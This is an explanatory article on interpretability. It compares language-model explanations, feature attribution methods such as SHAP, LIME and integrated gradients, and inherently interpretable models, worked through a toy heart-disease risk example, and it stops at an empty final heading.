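# Language model explanations compared with feature attribution and interpretable models

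## What is being explained, and the kinds of explanation compared

A predictive model is a procedure that uses facts about a case to estimate something nobody knows yet. A bank might use one to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Hospitals use them to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, gives the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease as a well-known example and notes that researchers publish thousands of new models every year. A model's inputs, or features, are the facts it uses, such as a patient's age, a blood pressure reading, the pixels of an X-ray, or the words of a clinical note.

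Many older medical models are equations that fit on a card. Collins and colleagues point out that models built with machine learning rarely reduce to a simple equation, and that sometimes it is unclear even which inputs they use. A neural network, the most common kind of large model today, passes its inputs through layers of connected nodes. Training adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes, so no person writes down the rules it ends up following. People want explanations because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, which nobody can follow by hand.

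A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, which writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a first stage of training on billions or trillions of examples, and a later stage in which developers reward outputs that people prefer. Many recent models write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model can describe how another predictive model behaves, and it can also be the predictive model itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, for example, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' records as short paragraphs and asked 18 language models to predict whether each patient had heart disease.

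### A toy model of heart disease

Differences between explanations are easier to see in a very small model. The one below has two inputs: whether the patient gets chest pain on exertion (exercise-induced angina), and whether the patient is over 60. The numbers are invented.

| Estimated risk of heart disease | 60 or under | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise-induced angina | 10% | 20% |
| Exercise-induced angina | 40% | 70% |

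The patient has both risk factors, so the model returns 70%. Angina alone adds 30 percentage points to the starting 10%, and age alone adds 10, which would make 50%. The other 20 points appear only when both factors are present, and there is no obvious reason to attribute them to one factor rather than the other.

Someone might ask why this patient got 70% or how the model treats age in general, and the correct answers can be quite different. Being over 60 raises this patient's estimate by 30 points, from 40% to 70%, but in a clinic where one patient in five has angina, it raises the estimate by only 14 points on average. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls explanations of individual predictions "local" and descriptions of a model's average behaviour "global". A doctor seeing one patient mostly needs a local explanation, and could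 be badly misled by a global one that ranks age as a minor factor.

### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. SHAP, one of the most popular tools, gives every feature a positive or negative value for how far it raised or lowered the prediction in a specific case, as *Explingo* (2024) describes. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. For an image or text, software can display the numbers as a saliency map, which highlights the regions or words that contributed most. Feature attribution is usually post hoc, which means that a separate procedure computes it after the model has made its prediction. Developers can therefore apply it to existing models without retraining them. For the toy patient, it would give one number for angina and one for age. Those two numbers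 have to include the 20 shared points, so a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell that those points depend on the combination.

With an inherently interpretable model, the structure of the model is the explanation. The toy model qualifies because its four-cell table shows everything it will ever do. Real examples include short decision trees, scoring tables, and models made of one curve per input. How interpretable such a model is depends partly on its size. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, but allows that people can still read a regression with hundreds of inputs one coefficient at a time. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more skeptical and treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs verification. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many language models weigh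 some words more heavily than others. Some researchers took attention weights to be readable explanations, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflected what drove the output.

A language model can turn the output of an explanation method into prose, called a verbalised explanation. In *LLMs for XAI* (2024), researchers gave language models SHAP explanations of predicted house prices and asked the models to convert them into simple narratives. They proposed judging the text by its soundness and completeness relative to the original explanation. For the toy patient, a verbalised explanation might read, "The main reason for the high estimate is chest pain on exertion. The patient's age raised it further." This text is two steps away from the prediction, because it describes an attribution that in turn describes the model. *How good is my story?* (2024) states that checking a narrative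 against a SHAP table shows whether the narrative is faithful to the model only if you assume that the table is. Other researchers have the language model work out the predictive model's logic without a SHAP table, for example from a selection of its predictions.

A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own answer. For example, a doctor might paste the toy patient's record into a chatbot, ask whether the patient has heart disease, and then ask why. This involves no separate risk model and no computed attribution. The explanation may follow the answer, or it may come first as a chain of thought, which the model then uses as input when it generates the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that this amounts to introspection. They argue that the model produces the explanation by the same process that produced the answer,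 and has no further information about how that process went. This is a reason for caution, but self-explanations could still be accurate, because a model could have learned to describe its own tendencies well.

### Two different objects

A verbalised explanation and a self-explanation can have identical wording but explain different things. A verbalised explanation is about a separate model, such as a hospital's risk score. If it mentions an input that isn't in the attribution table, anyone with the table can catch the mistake. A self-explanation is about the language model's own answer, and there is no attribution table to check it against.

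Self-explanations may also have an advantage that verbalised explanations lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that self-explanations helped observers predict a language model's behaviour more than explanations written by other language models did, even when those other models were stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compares several language models trained to describe internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Llama-3.1-8B itself did significantly better than Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative. Both results suggest that a model has some privileged access to itself. A language model describing a hospital's risk score has no such access to the score, and neither does the doctor, so evidence of self-knowledge doesn't support verbalised explanations. Equally, a language model that misreports its own reasons may still be able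 to read a table of SHAP values correctly.

Researchers often apply claims about one kind of explanation to another. Herrewijnen and colleagues define self-explanations as language models rationalising their own decisions, but they include translating other methods' output into plain language among the uses of self-explanations. Such translation may well be a good idea, but it isn't self-explanation by their definition. The evidence they review is on whether language models report their own reasons accurately, so it doesn't show how well the models would translate other methods' output.

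### What makes an explanation good

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that researchers often confused the two, and the toy patient example shows why the distinction matters.

A cardiologist would probably accept this explanation of the 70% estimate: "The patient is over 60, and the risk of heart disease rises with age, so the estimate is high." Age is a real risk factor, and the patient is over 60. But the model gives only 20% to a patient of the same age without angina. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful because it omits angina, which accounts for most of the estimate. A language model could do worse and cite the patient's cholesterol, which isn't an input to the toy model. A faithful explanation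 can also be implausible. "Being over 60 adds three times as many points if the patient has angina" is exactly true of the toy model, but a doctor might reasonably find it odd.

These mistakes are easy to spot because the whole toy model is visible. Realistic models aren't fully visible, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that a language model's reasoning offers no observable ground truth to compare an explanation against. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Faithfulness also seems to be a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and Jacovi and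 Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will never be found. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs.

The training of language models gives another reason to expect that their explanations may be plausible without being faithful. Developers train these models partly on human preferences, and people prefer explanations that sound right. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that this training could work against faithful self-explanations. The argument doesn't establish the size of this effect, so experiments are still needed to measure how unfaithful self-explanations are in practice.

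Simulatability compares how well an observer can predict a model's outputs with and without an explanation. Researchers usually test it with counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the input. Suppose a clinic counts any estimate of 30% or more as high risk, and an observer has read the explanation that mentions only age. For a patient aged 50 who has angina, the observer will probably guess low risk, but the model returns 40%. For a patient over 60 without angina, the observer will probably guess high risk, but the model returns 20%. Both guesses would be wrong, and the observer might well have done better without the explanation.

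With the clinic's cut-off of 30%, the label "high risk" depends entirely on angina, because every patient with angina is above it and every patient without angina is below. Age greatly affects the 70% figure but has no effect on the label, so whether "age contributed" is a faithful explanation depends on which output it is meant to explain.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and that people can follow an adviser they don't trust. Suppose the toy patient's record lists angina by mistake, and the chest pain came from a pulled muscle. The correct estimate would then be 20%. An explanation that names angina gives the doctor a reason to check that entry,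 while the one about age doesn't and may even reassure the doctor. If the record is right, a doctor who dismisses the 70% estimate is also relying on the model inappropriately.

Unfaithful explanations can still help people make decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove the model's answer. When the answer is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of how the model reached its answer. The example is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.

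### The claim under test

In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2024) argue that interpretability has become associated with a narrow set of techniques, such as saliency maps and transparent models, and that language models can widen its scope. They see two main opportunities. Natural language can convey more complex patterns than a chart can, at whatever level of detail the user asks for, and users can ask follow-up questions. One of their examples is Talk2Model, a system that lets people ask questions about a prediction model in dialogue and answers them by running explanation tools such as feature importance.

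Singh and colleagues acknowledge that language models can invent explanations with no basis in the evidence, and that fluent text makes it easy to drift away from that evidence. A language model with tens or hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers is also far harder to inspect than most of the models a hospital would want it to explain. Many language models are available only through a company's interface, which rules out methods that require access to the model's internals.

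Their definition of interpretation deliberately covers both interpreting a language model and using one to generate explanations. That is fine for a position paper about a research field, but evidence for the claim has to be sorted into these two kinds, because success at explaining a risk score through Talk2Model is little evidence about self-explanations.

To judge whether the opportunities outweigh the drawbacks, Singh and colleagues would ideally test whether using an explanation in a real setting improves an outcome that people care about. They put little weight on people's ratings of explanations, since high ratings may not lead to better results. Some of their own evidence falls short of this standard. In support of dialogue, they cite interviews in which decision-makers, including physicians, strongly preferred interactive explanations, but these interviews show a preference rather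 than an improved outcome. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the usefulness of explanations to people working with language technology ranged from none to considerable.

A revised version of the paper, *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, keeps the standard but acknowledges that studies with people are laborious and that an explanation that helps in one context may not help in another. A deeper limit is that better decisions don't show that an explanation was true, as the highlighted punctuation marks illustrate. A hospital choosing what to show doctors could perhaps accept that, but the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example could not. The judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. The explanation then has legal consequences, and one that is convincing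 but unfaithful may be the worst case.

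## Feature attribution and saliency maps

Every feature attribution comes from an explicit formula, so its exact meaning can be worked out, which is rarely true of a prose explanation. But there are many formulas, and users often misinterpret their numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families and conclude that every method depends on assumptions that users rarely see. The most important is usually the baseline, an input that stands for the absence of whatever needs explaining. For the toy patient, whose estimate is 70%, an obvious baseline is someone aged 60 or under without angina, whose estimate is 10%. The attribution then has to account for the 60-point difference.

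### Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME

Occlusion is the simplest method. It sets one input to its baseline value, runs the model again, and records how far the output falls:

score of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline value)

Here f is the model and x is the case. For an image, software produces a saliency map by sliding a patch across it and repeating the measurement at each position. For the toy patient, removing angina lowers the estimate from 70% to 20%, so angina scores 50. Removing age lowers it from 70% to 40%, so age scores 30. The scores add up to 80, although the patient's estimate is only 60 points above the baseline. Occlusion counts the 20 points that require both factors twice, because they disappear when either one is removed.

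Shapley values avoid the double counting. The method starts from the baseline, changes the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, and credits each input with the resulting change in the model's output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's credits.

| Order | Points for angina | Points for age |
|---|---|---|
| Angina first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Age first | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
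| Average | 40 | 20 |

Angina gets 40 points and age gets 20, which add up to 60. For d inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output from adding i to S.

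Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties. The contributions add up to the total, which attribution researchers call completeness. Interchangeable inputs get equal credit, and an input that never changes the output gets none. If one model is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. These properties are attractive, but splitting the toy patient's 20 shared points equally is still a convention.

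A direct calculation of exact Shapley values needs the model's output for every possible set of inputs, which is about a million sets for 20 inputs. TreeSHAP avoids this by using the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly, while KernelSHAP estimates the values for any model from a sample of the sets.

LIME, another popular tool, makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model g to the results, usually a linear one with few terms. It chooses the g that minimises

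Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the attribution. KernelSHAP solves the same kind of regression without the penalty, using the one set of weights that makes the coefficients equal Shapley values. LIME's usual weights carry no such guarantee, so its contributions need not add up to anything in particular.

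### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

For neural networks, using the gradient takes less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every input. The gradient can mislead where the output has levelled off. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the output rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at 1 is only about 0.034, so the gradient makes the input look almost irrelevant.

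Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, this gives 0.993, the full change. Integrated gradients are complete because they add up every small change in the output along the path from the baseline to the input. They also give identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if the networks are built differently. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The method needs gradients, so it can't explain a lookup table like the toy model.

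Grad-CAM is for image networks that scan a picture with small filters. The last scanning layer outputs a stack of coarse maps, A¹, A² and so on, each recording where one filter responded. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and adds them up:

weight αₖ = average over positions of ∂(class score)/∂Aᵏ

heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. The map's values do not add up to the prediction. The map is blurry, and at best it shows which parts of the image influenced the network, but not which features in those parts did so.

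### Contributions are not what-if answers

The Shapley value of 20 points for age is the average of its effect without angina, 10 points, and its effect with angina, 30 points. This patient has angina, so only the 30 applies, and the model would return an estimate of 40% for the same patient at 55. A doctor who reads "age: 20 points" could easily conclude that the estimate would be 50%.

Occlusion answers this what-if question correctly, but its scores don't add up to the 60 points. No formula can do both, because the correct what-if answers are 50 and 30, which sum to 80. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) proposes a partial solution, which is to name a specific changed version of the case and divide up the difference in score between the two. The user then at least chooses the comparison.

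### The baseline changes the answer

Suppose the baseline is a patient who is also over 60 but has no angina. The difference to explain is now 50 points, and angina gets all of it because the two patients don't differ in age. SHAP more often uses a background population. In a clinic where half the patients are over 60 and, independently, one in five has angina, the average estimate is 23%. Repeating the calculation against that average gives angina 36 points and age 11. Age therefore gets 20, 0 or 11 points for the same prediction by the same model, depending on the baseline, and all three calculations are correct.

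The choice of baseline is easier to overlook with images. Many implementations of integrated gradients use an all-black baseline, and the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels always get zero attribution. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a map made this way would give little attribution to the dark region that reveals a collapsed lung, even if the network relied on it.

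When inputs are correlated, replacing them independently can create patients who couldn't exist, such as one with a very high weight and a very low body mass index, and the training data contains no such cases. Averaging only over realistic patients who share the known values avoids this, but it makes a model that uses only body mass index appear to use weight as well, because weight predicts body mass index. Researchers disagree about which problem is worse.

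Sarpong and Commey reply that the baseline is part of the question an attribution answers, so attributions should differ when the baseline does. They want studies to report the baseline they used. This seems right, but reporting it only helps users who can see the baseline and care about that comparison. A doctor may well want to compare the patient with a healthy person, while the software uses whatever sample a developer loaded.

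### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attribution methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought raw attribution scores weren't comparable across methods. They were bothered instead when methods disagreed about which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down.

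The researchers then compared six methods on tabular data, text and images. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same large regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. When the team asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the respondent didn't know.

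The standard reply to disagreement between attribution methods is that they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only when the methods share a baseline and their other settings. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how methods mask features and count interactions, and searches for regions of the data where the methods agree. In the toy patient example, occlusion and Shapley values likewise give different numbers without either being wrong, and both rank angina first. Results can also vary within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) reports that changing the occlusion settings shifted the attributions for flood detection from radar images.

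The reply is mathematically convincing, but it does little for the practitioners in the interviews, who don't know what each method measures. If they keep whichever chart looks most sensible, they are selecting for plausibility and gain nothing from the formula's precision.

Some disagreement between attributions comes from the models themselves. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets, and found that at least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of pairs. In a census dataset, an audit for sex discrimination could flag one model and clear another that gave the same person the same result. The attributions may be right about both models, but then it would be a mistake to read either one as a fact about the person. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs that carry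 nearly the same information can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its tests, when two such inputs had equal effects, SHAP's ordering of them flipped about half the time.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

People may credit a saliency method because its maps highlight the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing learned remained. In the other, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise. A map that stays the same in these tests can't be explaining what the network learned.

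The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass, and its combination with Grad-CAM produced maps that barely changed. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers were randomised, because the method multiplies by the input image. But the signs were scrambled, which a map without signs would not show, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero once the comparison took signs into account.

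*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Random noise would score very well because it changes every time. The paper also points out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers filter out the grass in a photo, a faithful map should exclude it both before and after randomisation. In the paper's occlusion tests, Guided Backpropagation tracked the network's output better than plain gradients or integrated gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed.

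These are good reasons not to discard a method on this test alone. But the argument about lower layers doesn't apply to the end of the original experiment, where every layer was random and the Guided Backpropagation maps still hadn't changed. None of the replies justifies judging a map by its looks, either. The test is also easy to pass. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) notes that methods that only query the model's outputs pass automatically, because randomizing the model scrambles its outputs.

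### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what users can infer from SHAP and integrated gradients. For example, a hypothetical model might estimate risk from blood pressure alone, returning 10% at the baseline of 120 and 30% for a patient at 160. Completeness requires the attribution to be 20 points, whether the estimate is still rising at 160 or peaked at 150 and is now falling. A doctor therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a slightly lower reading would lower the estimate.

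The general theorem has three premises:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes cases outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with different behaviour further away. Moderately sized neural networks qualify.

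Under these premises, whichever two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, no test that uses only the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by building one model with each behaviour near the patient, then adjusting both models far from the patient until their attributions match.

The theorem describes a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real networks behave better. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method worked well on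 images. The networks were small and the team tested only 20 examples per network, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but the results suggest that the problem also occurs in practice.

Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP does satisfy completeness and linearity, and its values correctly divide the difference from the baseline. The theorem shows that we can't safely infer from those values how the model behaves near the case, although we can for linear models. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and the theorem doesn't cover models with two yes-or-no inputs, such as the toy one.

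Running the model on changed inputs still works. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. For the toy patient, one run with a younger age is enough. A user with a specific question about the model is usually better off running such tests than inferring the answer from a chart.

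### When the model is a language model

A language model is in one sense an ordinary classifier. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains how to compute Shapley values for the probability of a chosen token, such as "No", by deleting or replacing tokens in the prompt. But an answer usually has many tokens, and each is a separate prediction, so a question of eight tokens with an answer of six produces 48 attributions. Some commercial models also return only the text of their answers, without the probabilities.

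In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show how to compute attribution scores from a model's text answers alone. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, a list of symptoms and asked which disease the patient most likely had. Then they removed symptoms in different combinations and measured how similar each new answer was to the original. They used this similarity in place of the risk estimate. The scores therefore measure how much each symptom helps keep the answer the same, which isn't quite the same as how strongly it points to the disease, since a change of wording can also lower the similarity.

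Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which breaks completeness. The Shapley calculation for the toy patient uses the estimate for angina alone twice, once when adding angina to the baseline and once when adding age to angina. If a language model returned 40% the first time and 44% the second, angina would get 40 points and age 18, for a total of 58 instead of 60. Averaging many answers reduces the discrepancy but doesn't eliminate it. Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the first answer to each combination and reusing it, though they acknowledge that this can make the model look more consistent than it is.

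Storing answers also saves money. With ten symptoms, reusing them cuts the full calculation from about 10,000 model calls to 1,024, but each extra symptom still doubles the number. Naudot and colleagues also tried a window that varies only three neighbouring symptoms at a time, which needs about 64 calls but loses completeness and can treat equivalent symptoms unequally. In tests with four to ten symptoms, the stored-answer version agreed most consistently with the full calculation, removing one symptom at a time agreed least consistently, and the window fell in between. These tests used one model and compared each method with a Shapley calculation that was itself noisy, so they measure the quality of the approximation, not faithfulness.

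*Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models reading financial text, still lists heavy computation as a notable limitation. Each call takes more computation when the model writes a long chain of thought. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Bayes' rule to derive a score for each token from the model's own next-token probabilities, and tests the method on eight models. The method avoids the noise of sampled answers, but it only works where the developer makes the probabilities available.

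The choice of unit to score matters as much as the choice of formula. If a medical record reads "no chest pain", deleting the token "no" reverses a fact rather than removing one. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) contrasts methods that score tokens or grammatical phrases with its own, which scores whole factors relevant to a probability. For medical records, the most sensible unit is probably a single clinical fact, because the record still makes sense when one is missing.

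Scoring larger units of text can also hide information. One method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) scores each passage in a prompt by setting its tokens' negative scores to zero and adding up the rest. A passage can then look purely supportive even if some of its words count against the answer. The method counts a passage as a source of the answer if its share of the total score is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. Because the shares add up to one, at least one passage will qualify whenever any token scores above zero, even if the model would have given the same answer without any of the passages.

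## Models that can be read directly

A doctor can work out from an inherently interpretable model itself what it would return for the toy patient at age 55. With only SHAP values, the doctor would have to run the model again. Developers make inherently interpretable models by restricting their structure before training, for example to a few rules or to one curve per input.

### Scoring tables, rule lists and trees

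A sparse scoring system assigns points for a few yes-or-no facts and converts the total into a risk. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows one that estimates whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or older. Two more items cover other details of the arrest record.

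| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, so the risk is 73.1%. At age 30, the same person would score 1, so the risk would be 50.0%.

The table looks handmade, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the facts and the points. It searches whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the points that minimise

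average logistic loss + λ × (number of facts with non-zero points)

Logistic loss penalizes inaccurate estimates, most heavily when they are confident and wrong. λ is the extra loss the developer will accept to remove one line. The restriction to whole numbers makes the search hard, and rounding the output of an ordinary regression tends to give inaccurate tables. Doctors have written scoring tables by hand for decades, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months on such a table before using RiskSLIM.

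A rule list is a series of if-then statements. Rudin describes one that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. As a tree, the toy model would have a question about angina, then one about age, and end in one of four estimates. Trees are readable only when small. Rudin complains that older algorithms, which add conditions one by one, might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

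### Additive models and the Explainable Boosting Machine

A generalised additive model has one curve per input and adds up their values:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is a starting value, and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the contribution of input i, which a doctor can read off a chart. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. For risks this is usually the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. Many additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs:

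g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The toy model fits this form exactly, with percentage points as the scale:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 10 |
| Exercise-induced angina | +30 |
| Over 60 | +10 |
| Both angina and over 60 | +20 |

The patient with both risk factors gets 70. At age 55, the last two lines no longer apply, which leaves 40, matching the model's output of 40%. Subtracting the Shapley value for age, 20 points, wrongly gave 50%. The additive table avoids this mistake because it lists the 20 shared points on their own line instead of dividing them between angina and age.

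The numbers on individual lines still depend partly on convention. Software often measures each term relative to its average across patients, so the numbers change with the population, much as SHAP values change with the baseline. The lines still add up to the model's estimate for every patient, so answers to what-if questions don't change.

Whether a model needs a pairwise term also depends on the scale. On the odds scale, angina multiplies the toy model's starting odds by 6 and age multiplies them by 2.25. Together they give odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A model with separate terms for angina and age could reproduce the other three cells of the original table, but its prediction for this patient would be 10 percentage points too low.

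The Explainable Boosting Machine is a widely used additive model that learns its curves by boosting, or adding many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree may use only one input or one pair of inputs, so all the trees that use only blood pressure, for example, add up to a single staircase-shaped curve. Ordinary boosted trees, such as XGBoost's, can combine many inputs in one tree, so they can't be plotted this way.

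In tests reported in *BAM* (Koike, 2026), pairwise terms cut the Explainable Boosting Machine's error in predicting bike rentals from 99.8 to 49.4. But Koike objects that the resulting charts are often too irregular to interpret, and there can be many of them. The default setting allows five pairs per input, so a model with 20 inputs could have 20 curves and 100 two-dimensional charts. Koike's alternative limits each pair to a single smooth hill or valley, which makes the charts easier to read. With 15 of these pairs, the error on bike rentals was 66.0, so the predictions were less accurate than with the Explainable Boosting Machine's pairwise terms.

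Concept bottleneck models adapt the idea to images, where curves for individual pixels would be useless. A neural network first estimates named concepts, such as fluid around the lung, and a simple model then turns the concepts into a diagnosis. A radiologist who disagrees about the fluid can change that entry and see the new diagnosis. Only the second step is readable, so the radiologist can't see why the network detected fluid.

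### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Rudin also argues that on structured data (tables with meaningful columns), simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones. If both claims are true, a court or hospital that uses a black box gains little accuracy and has to rely on explanations that are sometimes false, so high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

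The claim that explanations must be wrong applies best when the explanation is a second model that imitates the black box. If the second model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. A second model that agrees closely can still mislead, because it may use different features from the black box. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The linear model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

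But many explanations don't try to imitate the model. "Without angina, the estimate would be 20%" is exactly true of the toy model, and would be equally true of a neural network that returned the same two numbers. A correctly computed Shapley value is also a true answer to a narrow question. The claim therefore holds only in the weaker form that post hoc explanations must be incomplete.

Readable models can be used to check post hoc methods, because the importance of each input can be calculated directly from the model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an Explainable Boosting Machine to identify people who had had a heart attack. They ranked the inputs by importance using the model itself, then ran KernelSHAP and LIME on it as if it were a black box. On a scale where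 1 means an identical ranking, KernelSHAP scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 however many samples it used, and its ten most important inputs included only about six of the true top ten. Different definitions of importance could account for some of the gap, and a global ranking does not explain one patient's estimate. But a developer who relied on LIME would have been wrong about several of the model's main inputs.

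### The accuracy gap

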